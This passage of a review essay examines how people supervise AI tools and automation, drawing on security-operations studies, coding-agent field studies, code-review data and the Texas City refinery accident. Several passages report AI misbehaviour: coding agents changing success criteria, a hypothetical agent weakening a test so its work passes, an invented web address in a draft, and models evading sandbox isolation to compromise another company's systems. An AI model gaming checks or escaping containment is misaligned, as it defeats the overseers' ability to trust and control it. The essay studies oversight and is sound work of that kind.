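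Usage was also uneven. Participation was voluntary, and 34 of the 45 analysts used the model only lightly, while one asked roughly 600 questions. The model was an old version of GPT-4, from June 2023, and could not investigate an alert by itself as newer agents can.

Analysts in the trial kept the formal authority to decide. The researchers had no performance measures or interviews, so they could not establish whether analysts decided better or faster, or how much control analysts felt they had. The records contain no direct evidence on whether priorities became clearer or who had to answer for mistakes.

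### An agent that investigates and drafts the report

A later study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), followed an AI agent that could gather evidence itself. The researchers spent fourteen months in the security operations centre of a large American university, where two of them worked as analysts and built the agent, called the Companion. It looked up information in the centre's systems and outside databases, then drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It could read data but not change anything, and an analyst had to close each case.

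Six other analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets. They reused at least part of its text on 91%, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommendation on 69%. Banstola and colleagues describe keeping the content and accepting the judgement as separate acts. The table, derived from the counts in their paper, shows how the verdicts changed.

| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst closed it as benign | Analyst left it uncertain | Analyst closed it as malicious |
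|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts influenced the outcome substantially. Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility gives them a score of about 0.56 on these counts, while someone who approves everything would score 0. This is partly because the analysts had information that the Companion lacked. Fifteen of the 26 tickets they changed from uncertain to benign involved the same kind of internet connection, which looks suspicious by itself but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices.

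However, analysts made 34 verdicts less serious and only two more serious, and they accepted every benign verdict. If the Companion had dismissed a real attack, the study would probably not have revealed it, because nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. The results therefore show that analysts could reject a false alarm, but not that they could catch an attack the Companion had missed. Failing to catch such an attack is the omission error that worries researchers on automation bias.

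#### What the screen showed

At first the Companion reported its findings only in text. Analysts used it on only three tickets in the first four weeks, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then made it attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted, and in the last four weeks analysts used it on 47.9% of the centre's tickets.

Banstola and colleagues think the screenshots mattered because the language model could invent a sentence about a search result but could not produce an image of the page, so an analyst could check the result at a glance. The comparison is weak because only three tickets came before the change, and analysts were also getting used to the tool.

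A genuine screenshot can also support a wrong conclusion. In one case, an alert mentioned a piece of malware only as background, but the Companion treated it as if it had been found on the computer under investigation and looked it up in a public database. A screenshot of the database entry would have confirmed that the malware existed, but not that the computer was infected. The analyst rejected the Companion's verdict.

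In another case, the Companion's draft included a suspicious web address that appeared nowhere in its evidence. The address looked just like a real finding, and the analyst discovered that it was invented only by asking where it had come from. The equivalent for the plant operator would be to see the sensor readings behind a proposal and also be able to ask why the optimiser selected them as relevant.

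Explaining an AI tool's outputs does not always help its users. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which security analysts made little use of an AI tool that explained its outputs, and the tool did not make them more accurate.

#### Control over the tool, and the record it leaves

Analysts could control part of their working method by rewriting the Companion's standing instructions, including the order in which it investigated and the layout of its reports. They also kept more of the drafts produced under their own instructions, with a median of 98.2% of the text matching their final report, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. The figures don't measure the drafts' accuracy. A draft that follows an analyst's own habits may be easier for her to check, but it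 may also miss the same things she does.

The study offers only indirect evidence on goals because the researchers did not ask analysts how clear theirs were. In seven cases the Companion called a ticket malicious and the analyst called it benign. In four of these, the traffic resembled an attack but the firewall had already blocked it. Apparently the Companion based its verdict on the attempt, while the analysts based theirs on the lack of harm. A rule about which basis to use might have settled the disagreement.

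Analysts put their names to the reports and remained formally responsible for the decisions. But on 26 tickets they removed the Companion's statement of uncertainty, and only the research team could see the full logs. If one of those tickets had later turned out to be a real attack, the centre's managers would have found a firm verdict under an analyst's name and no sign that the Companion had flagged uncertainty.

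The analysts may have been right to remove it, since they often had knowledge the Companion lacked. They also had reason to be careful, because the university had not officially adopted the tool and they used it at their own risk. But near the end of the study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The study was too short to show whether relying on the tool in this way would weaken analysts' ability to investigate without it.

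### Whether the tool may act by itself

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked in security operations centres at 17 organisations about what they would allow a language model to do (*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, 2026). Participants included analysts, engineers and managers, most of them in Western Europe.

Participants valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat news, but most rejected them for central decisions such as detecting and analysing attacks. One objected that "you cannot roll the dice when generating alarms". Another described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information that they were scheduled.

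Security staff disagreed about letting a model respond to an attack. One analyst considered automatic action too risky. Another thought delay was the greater risk, because an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees already used a language model to automate part of the response, for example when one account appeared to log in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

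The argument about the locked account depends on being able to undo the action. A person who can reverse a decision the next morning keeps some control without approving it in advance. The same reasoning would not justify letting the plant's optimiser raise the column's temperature unsupervised, because overriding it afterwards could not undo an overheated batch or an explosion.

The disagreement also suggests that people in the same kind of centre can have different goals. Security chiefs stressed that the number of alerts forced them to automate, while many analysts were more concerned with reliability. As participants imagined delegating more to the models, they worried less about false alarms and more about attacks that everyone would miss. Thurner and colleagues did not measure goal clarity, so we cannot tell from the interviews whether the tools made these priorities more or less clear.

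Participants also wanted humans to keep final responsibility when a model helped to plan the response to an attack. This was their view of how responsibility should work, not a report of whom their employers blamed after a failure. The researchers separated statements based on actual use from expectations, which included the idea of a model detecting unusual activity in system logs by itself.

### Drilling rigs, power grids, railways and air traffic

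There is less evidence about current AI tools in the industries that gave rise to most theories of supervision. Few AI tools are in routine use there yet, so much of the evidence comes from designers, regulators and companies planning future systems.

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) is based on a workshop with grid, railway and air-traffic organisations from several European countries, and some of these organisations' staff co-wrote it. Its descriptions of current work are useful evidence about who makes decisions now, but the AI systems it discusses are proposals.

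Power-grid engineers mostly look for solutions by hand and test them in simulations. If a line is about to overload, they can change how the grid is connected, ask power stations to produce more or less, limit consumption or use batteries. When several operators are involved, they follow preset rules about who leads, based for example on which region is affected. A proposed AI assistant would recommend actions and learn from the engineers' responses.

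The latest time to decide on any such action is the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. Suppose a line will disconnect itself at 14:30 and a power station needs twenty minutes to change its output. The engineer must decide by 14:10. If the assistant makes its recommendation at 14:09, she has the authority to reject it but only a minute to find something better. A screen that showed the recommendation without the 14:10 limit would hide how little control she had.

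For railways, the companies are considering two arrangements. In the first, the AI system reschedules trains by itself after a disruption, and supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority. Dispatchers would lose the chance to reject individual decisions but gain a more explicit role in setting goals. Someone would have to choose, for example, whether the settings should delay freight trains to keep express trains on time. In the second arrangement, a human dispatcher and an AI assistant both suggest solutions and check each other's.

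Air traffic supervisors decide when to split a region of airspace between controllers and when to merge regions again, but no single system brings together the relevant information. Mussi and colleagues propose a tool that would predict when a change was needed and either recommend it or carry it out. They leave both options open, so it is unclear whether supervisors would keep the final say.

#### What drillers need to see, and when systems disagree

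Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, reports that the driller's job is also moving from direct control to monitoring and intervention. Its article describes research at the institute NORCE on drilling systems that make their own decisions. Rodica Mihai, a senior researcher at NORCE, says that not everything in a well can be measured directly, and that a driller who lacks insight into the system may not recognise when to step in.

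The researchers recommend showing different information to different people. Those running the operation need to see what the system is doing and how uncertain it is, while those in more supervisory roles need to understand its limitations. Too much information would make the situation harder to grasp. The researchers also propose a method called Safe Mode Management, in which a system that encounters something unexpected enters a temporary safe state before handing over control. This would give the driller time to work out what was happening before taking over.

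Drilling systems from different suppliers increasingly have to work together, and they may assess the same situation differently because they use different data and models. Mihai regards detecting and flagging these conflicts automatically as an open problem. A flag would help, but the driller would still have to work out which system to trust and who had the authority to choose. If the plant's optimiser recommended a higher temperature while a separate monitoring system warned of rising pressure, the operator would need to know which took precedence and whether both relied on the same sensor.

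The research behind Havtil's article used three "what if" scenarios rather than observations of drillers at work. It can therefore identify plausible ways to lose control, but not how often crews lose it or whether a safe state helps them recover. Neither this research nor the proposals for grids, railways and airspace tested whether operators understood their priorities better. They also don't show whom an employer would blame if an operator followed the wrong system.

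### When AI assists, decides or directs

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 American workers, who also demonstrated how they used their systems. Studies of a single tool cannot easily show what happens as authority moves from a person to a machine, so the paper covers systems that already had different amounts of authority. Six participants worked in healthcare, five in finance and none in a control room. The other five worked in management settings, which included managers and crew members at a chain where software assigned shifts and tasks.

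| AI's role | Who decided | What workers had to answer for | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, in healthcare | The clinician | Their own decision | Reasons to doubt the AI's advice, suited to their expertise |
| Arbiter, in finance | The AI system | Explaining its decision to a customer | Reasons they could pass on, and a way to correct a case |
| Manager, in management settings | The AI's output was the expected course | Any departure from that output | A way to see and challenge its patterns over time |

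The clinicians had the authority to make the decision and were responsible for it. One radiologist wanted the system to warn him when, for example, poor image quality might make it miss a bleed. He could already disagree with the system, so better information could give him more actual control.

In banking, an automated system approved or refused loans, but customers asked the staff in front of them to explain the decisions. One loan officer could not explain why two similar applicants had received different decisions. Other staff had seen bankruptcies caused by medical-insurance events or natural disasters. They thought the system had missed these circumstances, but they had little means of correcting it. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes even though some or all of the authority over those outcomes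 has moved to the AI.

A better explanation would help the loan officer talk to the customer, but would not let him change the decision. Similarly, if the company shows the operator the optimiser's reasoning but removes her reject button, she could explain a failure more clearly but still could not prevent it.

In the third group, the AI's authority sometimes depended on custom. A recruiting director had the formal right to reject his system's recommendation, but he would then have to explain himself to his team, whereas nobody asked him to justify agreeing with it. He said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

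The line between an assistant and a manager can blur when rejecting an AI tool's proposal takes more work than approving it. Suppose a plant operator has to write a report each time she rejects one of an optimiser's proposals but can approve one with a click. The optimiser would have gained some of a manager's authority without any change to its software. A researcher who looked only at the screen would classify it as an assistant. To see how the operator and her manager treated a rejection, the researcher would have to watch a few shifts.

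The interviews contain some evidence about goals, although Lee and colleagues did not set out to measure them. A crew member wondered why the system always put the same colleague at the bar, and guessed that it was a reward for speed. He did not know the system's goal, so he could not tell whether the assignment was sensible or fair. A supply-chain analyst, by contrast, complained that people who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work.

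The main weakness is that each role corresponds almost entirely to one kind of workplace. Loan officers may want explanations for customers because an AI system makes the decisions, or because dealing with customers is their job. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these possibilities. A study modelled on Barley's work in hospitals could do so by comparing what happens when the same system is wrong in two workplaces, one where staff may freely overrule it and one where they must justify doing so.

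## Field studies of engineers who supervise coding agents

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) cite this figure alongside a 2025 statement by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of Microsoft's projects. Outsiders cannot check either figure, and both companies sell AI coding tools. "Approved by engineers" could mean anything from reading every line to clicking once.

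The figure for public code is lower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. By the end of the study period, 17% of their pull requests contained traces of AI-written code. A pull request is a proposed change that needs approval before it is merged into the shared code. The true share is probably higher, because engineers can copy code from an AI tool without leaving a trace.

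### Time spent writing and checking code

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI assistants, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In the second survey, 82% of the 101 respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used an assistant, and 2% said they spent more. The figure was already 80% in the first survey, so most of the change came before the study began.

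The engineers did not obviously spend the saved time on checking. Respondents rated the change in their time on six tasks from 1 (much less time) to 5 (much more time), with 3 meaning "about the same". Among the 88 people who rated the tasks in both surveys, the second-survey averages were 2.40 for designing, writing and reorganising code and 2.92 for reviewing, testing and debugging. These engineers therefore thought they spent slightly less time on checking too, but that the reduction was much smaller than for writing code. The gap between the two averages doubled in six months, from 0.26 to 0.53 points, which was the only significant change in how they divided their time.

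Vella and Blincoe suspect that standard task names miss some of the checking engineers do, because an engineer who glances at a suggestion and rejects it may not think of this as "reviewing code". They propose the term *supervisory engineering work* for directing an AI tool, evaluating its output and correcting it.

They also argue that this work differs from supervising an industrial process. The engineer has no fixed target to compare the output with and so has to judge each piece of code separately. The work is active, whereas much of the older research concerned people who mostly watched. The engineer also decides with each request what to hand over to the agent. The billing engineer can write a difficult tax calculation himself and leave its tests to the agent, but the plant operator can't divide the optimiser's work in that way.

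Most respondents used tools less independent than today's coding agents. An engineer who hands an agent an hour of work makes fewer of these choices, and each one covers more code.

Computer logs are another reason for caution about the 82%. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 56.5% of survey respondents said that AI tools had reduced the time they spent coding, and 14.5% said it had increased. But in the logs, the number of characters AI users typed per month rose by an average of 587 each month, compared with 75 for people who did not use AI. Typing more doesn't prove that someone spent more time coding, but it suggests that people can feel relieved of writing without writing less.

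Engineers also disagree about whether supervision is easier. In both of Vella and Blincoe's surveys, 84% said AI had made them more productive. But among those who answered both, the share who said it had worsened their concentration, mental effort or speed of feedback rose from 14% to 27%. The sample did not include people who had given up on AI tools, so the surveys may understate dissatisfaction.

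*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study that includes a staff survey, found that 31% of technical staff who used agents reported a higher mental load because of them, while 51% reported a lower one. Of the 67 people who described how they lost time, 49% mentioned wrong or poor output, some of which had looked plausible, and 18% mentioned checking. Respondents often used agents in unfamiliar code or for technologies they did not normally work with. Agents can be especially useful in such work, but engineers are less able to tell whether the result is right.

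### Seven stages of supervising an agent

Surveys cannot show how an engineer supervises a single piece of work from start to finish. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects for about forty minutes each. The developers shared their screens and explained their thinking as they worked, then drew diagrams of how they supervised. The researchers derived seven stages of supervision from these diagrams.

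| Stage | What the developer does | Nearest of Sheridan's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes down goals, limits and what counts as success | Plan, and the first round of teaching |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes | Monitor |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | None |
| Review | Reads the finished code, runs tests and tries the feature | Part of monitoring |
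| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Teach, after an intervention |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code by hand | Intervene |
| Update assets | Saves lessons in files that will guide the agent next time | Learn |

Engineers do the first round of teaching while they plan, because an agent can act on a plan in ordinary language. One developer said that "the planning itself was the teaching". The plant operator has to translate her plan into a purity target and a temperature limit, but the billing engineer's description of the change is both his plan and his instruction.

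Supervising coding agents differs most from older accounts of supervision in the time spent waiting. While the agent worked, some developers started another agent or planned the next task, and one said he sometimes watched YouTube. Others read the agent's output on and off. As a result, developers found many faults only during review, after the agent had finished.

Learning changes too. In Sheridan's account, the supervisor understands the system better after each task. The developers sometimes wrote their lessons into instruction files instead, for the agent to follow next time. If the billing engineer records that amounts must be rounded at the end of a calculation, the agent may stop getting this wrong even if the engineer later forgets the rule.

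Park and colleagues then used the seven stages to analyse 102 Reddit discussions about coding agents, with about 12,900 comments, from May to August 2026. In an initial sample of thirty discussions, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Of these, 366 were about review, but only 73 were about monitoring and 40 about manual fixes. The counts measure what developers discussed, which may differ from how they spent their time.

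#### What developers found hard

Three demands recurred in the Reddit discussions. One was to keep the agent's work in line with the developer's intentions. Agents misread plans, added features nobody had requested and sometimes changed the criteria for success as they worked. Correcting them could make the problem worse, because over a long session an agent might build on its own earlier assumptions.

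Another was to enforce standards that go beyond working code. Developers complained of code that passed its tests but was repetitive or needlessly complicated. For example, a billing change might produce correct invoices but repeat a tax rule in four places, so anyone who later updated the rule would have to find all four.

Developers also struggled to keep understanding code they had not written. Some read the agent's reasoning while it worked or studied the finished code, which one described as a way to "stay in control". Others continued to write the hardest parts themselves to keep a clear idea of how the system fitted together. Bainbridge similarly argued that people keep their knowledge of a process by using it.

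#### How they coped

Developers put more effort into planning, delegated some supervision to other agents, and turned repeated corrections into files or automatic checks.

Careful plans listed what the agent must not do, which files it could change and a test for when the work was finished. For the billing change, the engineer could write that the job is done when the new tax test passes and nothing outside the invoice file has changed. Writing this guides the agent, and it can also increase the engineer's goal clarity because he has to decide what he wants. But one observed developer said that a plan never captures all of his intent, and that he discovers the gaps only when he reviews the result.

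Some developers shared the supervision by having one agent write the code and another, often made by a different company, look for faults. They repeated this until the second agent found no more faults, and then looked at the result themselves. Others ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and unnecessary complexity, because a single general review tended to produce vague advice.

The automatic checks included *hooks*, small programs that run at fixed points in the agent's work. One developer said an agent might ignore a written instruction once it had a lot of other text to consider, whereas a hook runs every time. A hook that tests the invoice code after each edit would catch a broken calculation before the agent built anything else on it.

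These findings do not show which strategy works best. Park and colleagues did not compare the quality of the resulting code, and nobody checked the Reddit users' claims, such as one that agents ran unattended for days and produced clean code. The observed developers also saw Sheridan's five functions before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced how they divided their work.

### Limits that the company sets

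The developers Park and colleagues observed could choose their own agents, but an employee may not have that choice. *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) found that engineers' control depended mainly on company policy, default tool settings and automatic checks, which were in place before anyone's preferences mattered. For example, one lead engineer at a financial technology company had used two coding agents, but not at work.

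In the first part of the study, five senior engineers described problems that require experience and helped the researchers turn one of them into a debugging task. The researchers hid the error messages, so the fault was not immediately visible. Ten junior engineers with no more than a year of full-time experience then had half an hour to solve the task with the AI coding tool Cursor. Finally, five other senior engineers reviewed the juniors' code and their requests to the AI.

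Within the limits set by their companies, junior and senior engineers both kept control of familiar work by giving the agent small, specific requests. On unfamiliar work, juniors often relied on the agent too much, or tried to correct its errors with little sense of what was wrong. Seniors used it more selectively, for ideas or simple tasks.

Two engineers with the same permission to reject an agent's work can therefore have different levels of actual control. The comparison is informal, though, because the seniors did not attempt the debugging task. The evidence for what they would have done comes from interviews, and experienced people may describe their habits as more careful than they are.

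Companies can also leave the division of work unclear. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, analysed articles and other records from 2025 by four prominent early users of agents, then surveyed other developers in 2026. Only the early users could decide what the software was for and how to structure it, though agents could draft a specification or suggest alternatives. By 2026 agents took part in far more of the work, but still mainly in supporting roles.

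The developers in the 2026 survey had different ideas of what it means to collaborate with an agent. Most divided the work into steps for the person, steps for the agent and steps for both, and some thought about the development process as a whole. Some of the divisions reflected personal taste more than engineering reasons. Ververs and colleagues expect these differences to cause friction within teams, and think developers will need to redefine their roles repeatedly as agents improve.

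They did not measure role clarity, but it could decline. The billing engineer might leave security checks to the agent and assume a colleague will review them, while the colleague assumes the engineer already has. Even if they agree on who reviews the checks, a new version of the agent could reopen the question.

### A company that doubled its output

Supervision takes time, and a company may want the time that AI saves to go into more output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured as merged pull requests per engineer each month.

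Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests opened per developer each month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026. By then, about 90% of all pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

AI tools probably caused only part of this rise. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI with coworkers whose use had not changed in the same month, and their main estimate of the effect was a 1.46-fold increase. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

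#### What happens to the time for each review

If each developer reviews as many changes as he writes and his review hours stay the same, going from 21.2 to 44.3 changes a month cuts review time per change by about 52%. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) found that the median review time among 100 developers at five companies was about three hours a week, or roughly 12 hours a month. With 12 hours a month, a developer would have about 34 minutes per change at the lower volume and 16 at the higher. The percentage decrease would be the same for any fixed number of hours.

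However, the company's review capacity did change. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because there were more active developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The calculation's result depends on which of these changes it includes.

| Assumption | Fall in review time per change |
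|---|---|
| The company's total review hours stay the same, and people review every change | 68% |
| Each developer's review hours stay the same, and people review every change | 52% |
| Each reviewer's hours stay the same, and each handles twice as many changes, as He and colleagues report | 50% |
| Each reviewer's hours stay the same, there are 1.5 times as many reviewers, and people review 68% of changes instead of 89% | 37% |

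For the last row, the number of changes with a human review grows by a factor of 3.1 × 0.68/0.89, or about 2.4. Dividing 1.5 by 2.4 leaves about 63% of the original time for each reviewed change. This is the most favourable result, but the company achieved it partly by letting more changes through without human review.

These percentages are estimates, because the paper reports no review hours. Reviewers may have worked longer or used AI tools to read faster. But the typical change was also about 1.7 times as long, so if the time per change fell by 37%, the time per line would have fallen by nearly two-thirds.

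#### What reviewers did

By at least one measure in the company's records, review became less thorough. People commented on about 39% of pull requests before the mandate and only 21% by the end, while the share they approved without a comment stayed at about half. There were so many more pull requests that the number with human comments still rose by roughly two-thirds, so people did more reviewing in total but could not keep up with the increase.

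The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. It is unlikely that all the extra changes were good enough to need no comments, although a reviewer might approve a change silently after reading it closely and finding nothing wrong.

Automatic review filled much of the gap, with AI tools reviewing about 19% of pull requests at the start of the study and 84% at the end. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

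Pull requests with the AI label took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than the same developer's other pull requests of similar size. This doesn't contradict the calculation, which covers only working time. The time between review and merging can also include waiting in a queue.

#### Whether the quality of the software fell

The available signs don't show that more faults got through, as might have happened if people had less time for each change. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. These steady figures are evidence against the view that the company's reviewers lost control.

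The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%. He et al. call this essentially flat, but the share that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more pull requests, or developers may have abandoned more. In either case, the company was not accepting everything its agents produced.

Several explanations could reconcile thinner review with stable quality. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people would otherwise have found. Human review may never have caught many faults, in which case losing some of it would do little immediate damage. Or the faults may not have appeared yet, since developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and even then they may repair the fault instead. In the same analysis, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The records don't show whether those fixes dealt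 with old faults or new ones.

Reviews also help engineers learn how their colleagues' code works. Two weeks of data after each change would not show whether the company had lost some of that knowledge. Such a loss would matter when an engineer had to repair an unfamiliar part of the system during a failure.

The target was very clear, but it covered only output. The billing engineer at such a company would know that his managers wanted twice as many merged changes. Unless they also told him how much checking each change needed, he would have to decide for himself how much care to give up. He et al. did not ask developers how clear their priorities were, but they found that the company's measure of success included the extra output and not the change in who reviewed the code.

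### Reviewing the AI's review

The company in that study may be unusual because it did not limit spending on AI tools, but developers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

In a survey by Dorner and colleagues, conducted between December 2024 and November 2025, 47% of developers expected to spend more time on review in five years and 23% expected to spend less. Many respondents mentioned AI when asked what would change, although the questionnaire did not focus on it.

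Most expected AI tools to handle routine checks before a person looked at the design and purpose of the code. One predicted that people would have to review the code "and also the AI review of the code". This was a forecast for the next five years, but at the company studied by He and colleagues, AI already reviewed more changes than people did.

An AI review can save a person time if it points to a real fault, but it can also add work because the person must judge the review as well as the work itself. Suppose the AI reviewer warns the billing engineer about six possible faults, only one of which is real. He has to investigate all six, then decide how long to look for faults the AI missed. If he stops after the six, his review covers only what the AI noticed, which is how omission errors occur.

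Another participant doubted that AI should both write and review the same code, because it would miss its own mistakes. The Reddit users who paired agents from different companies were trying to avoid this. Their approach could help if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but neither study tested whether they do.

People may also review AI-written code less often for reasons that have little to do with AI. In the open-source projects examined by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no traces of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. But the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for it.

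The same study found a much lower review rate, below 30%, for what it calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI pull requests. The low rate therefore did not begin with agents, although agents may have reduced it further. These contributors may have worked largely alone, or others may already have trusted them.

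### Whether approving without watching is still control

Developers who leave an agent running and approve only the finished work give up the chance to stop a bad step as it happens. They keep actual control only if they can still notice a problem, understand it and change the outcome in time.

Preventing harm by checking finished work is easier in software than in most industrial work, because a change to a billing program, for example, doesn't affect customers until someone releases it. If the engineer finds a fault in the finished code before release, he can prevent the harm as fully as if he had watched the agent write it. He may even judge the code better, because he can see how the parts fit together. He also exercises some control in advance if he tells the agent which files to leave alone and sets a hook to enforce that.

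That argument assumes that the agent's individual steps do no harm. An agent may have access to a customer database, a company network or the internet, and reviewing its finished code cannot undo what it did there. Kainan and Hershman describe how OpenAI's models, during security tests in July 2026, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. An engineer who reviews only finished work therefore needs firm limits on what the agent can reach.

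The argument also assumes that the final review can find the faults. Suppose the agent could not make the tax test pass, so it weakened the test. The change would then meet the condition for finishing, and an engineer who looked only at the test results would approve it. He could find the problem by comparing the new test with the old one, but he would need time and some knowledge of tax rules. If he lacked either, he would see no good reason to use his authority to reject the change.

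For these reasons, approving finished work can be a different form of control rather than just less control. The field studies support this possibility but don't prove it. They show that developers plan, set limits and check results, but not how many faults this catches, because none of the researchers planted known faults and counted how many the developers found.

A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same agent, total time and hidden faults, then have one group approve each step and the other approve only the finished work. If watching each step gives people control, the first group should find more faults. If it mainly uses up their attention, the second group might do better.

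Control can also move from one person to another. At the company that doubled its output, nearly a third of pull requests had no human review by the end. Whoever chose which changes could skip review made the important decisions about them. A company could therefore keep firm control of its software while most of its engineers had less. The billing engineer keeps much of that control if he writes the rules for his own agents, but if a central team writes them, he is in a similar position to the plant operator whose optimiser gets its objectives from a group far from the plant.

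### Who answers for the agent's work

Responsibility has shifted to agents much less than the work has. Ververs and colleagues found that humans were still firmly accountable in 2026, even though agents did more. In the survey by Dorner and colleagues, some developers expected human review to remain necessary, partly because companies would want protection from lawsuits. This agrees with the experiment in which developers were willing to take responsibility for production code that no longer felt like their own.

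Colleagues also judge each other by how they use AI. One of Vella and Blincoe's respondents would not risk their reputation on an AI tool's answer without confirming it elsewhere. Another had much less trust that heavy AI users knew what their own code did. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a few respondents said communication changed most when AI-written submissions lacked context or when no one seemed accountable for them.

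These remarks describe what people expected of one another during normal work. None of the studies examined whom the company blamed after a serious failure.

The records engineers keep could make that hard to judge fairly. A software project's history usually shows what changed and who submitted it, but not which model wrote the code, what instructions it received or what else it did. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose a signed record that links each change to the agent sessions behind it. They describe the design but report no results from its use.

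The record must name an accountable owner, but naming a human reviewer is optional. In the worked example, the same person fills both roles. After a failure, the record would help an investigator reconstruct what the agent did, but it would not show whether the person named in it had enough time and knowledge to catch the mistake.

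## Accident investigations: who had control and who was blamed

US agencies investigated an oil refinery explosion and a fatal crash involving a self-driving test car. Their reports show what the supervisors saw, what they could have done and which earlier decisions had shaped their jobs. The public evidence on a series of outages at Amazon consists of press reports and the company's replies.

### The Texas City refinery explosion

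On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance and overfilled it. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured another 180. The official account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

The accident involved no AI, but the board operator was doing supervisory control. The operator ran the tower from a computerised control board and depended on instruments to know what was happening inside the tower.

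The startup procedure required the crew to use a valve to send liquid from the tower to storage. An operator closed the valve, and the crew pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out. However, the procedure was outdated and did not address problems that recurred during startups, so operators had come to believe that they could alter or ignore it. Although the written instructions were explicit, it was unclear which ones mattered in practice.

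The instruments were also misleading. At 1:04 p.m., sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid in the 170-foot tower had reached 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The level indicator had shown the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a backup high-level alarm did not sound. Workers had reported faults in the indicator before the startup, but the refinery went ahead anyway.

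Comparing the flows in and out could have shown that the tower was filling up, because it took in liquid for three hours and released none. But the operator's screen showed the flow out of the unit and not the flow into it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operator had causal power, since opening the valve would have drained the tower, but lacked epistemic access.

#### What BP had changed

BP took over the refinery after merging with its previous owner, Amoco, in 1999. BP set a target of cutting the budget by 25% that year and by another 25% in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. The refinery reduced operator staffing and cut its central training department from 28 people to eight. Operators had no simulator to practise startups on.

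A staffing assessment had recommended an extra board operator for every startup of this unit, but managers did not assign one that day. The control board also served two other units. The operators had worked twelve-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, so they were probably tired. The previous shift had also passed on critical information poorly.

These decisions show how a restructuring can weaken supervision without any new tool, but the investigation cannot establish how much each one contributed. An extra board operator would have seen the same false level, but the added time to question it and compare the flows would have helped.

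Johnsen and Park attribute the explosion to a high workload and a large number of alarms. The official findings are consistent with a high workload, but they emphasise false readings and an alarm that did not sound. Fewer alarms would not have corrected the false level reading on the operator's screen.

#### Who bore the consequences

All fifteen people who died were contractors working in and around temporary trailers. BP had placed some of the trailers as close as 121 feet to the equipment that released the liquid. The federal workplace safety regulator fined BP $21 million, the largest fine it had issued until then. The fine was about 1.4% of the financial losses, which exceeded $1.5 billion.

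BP's own investigation emphasised the operators' role. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), the company concluded that one of the critical factors was that staff had not followed established procedures. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, said corporate leaders "at the highest level" were accountable for safe operation.

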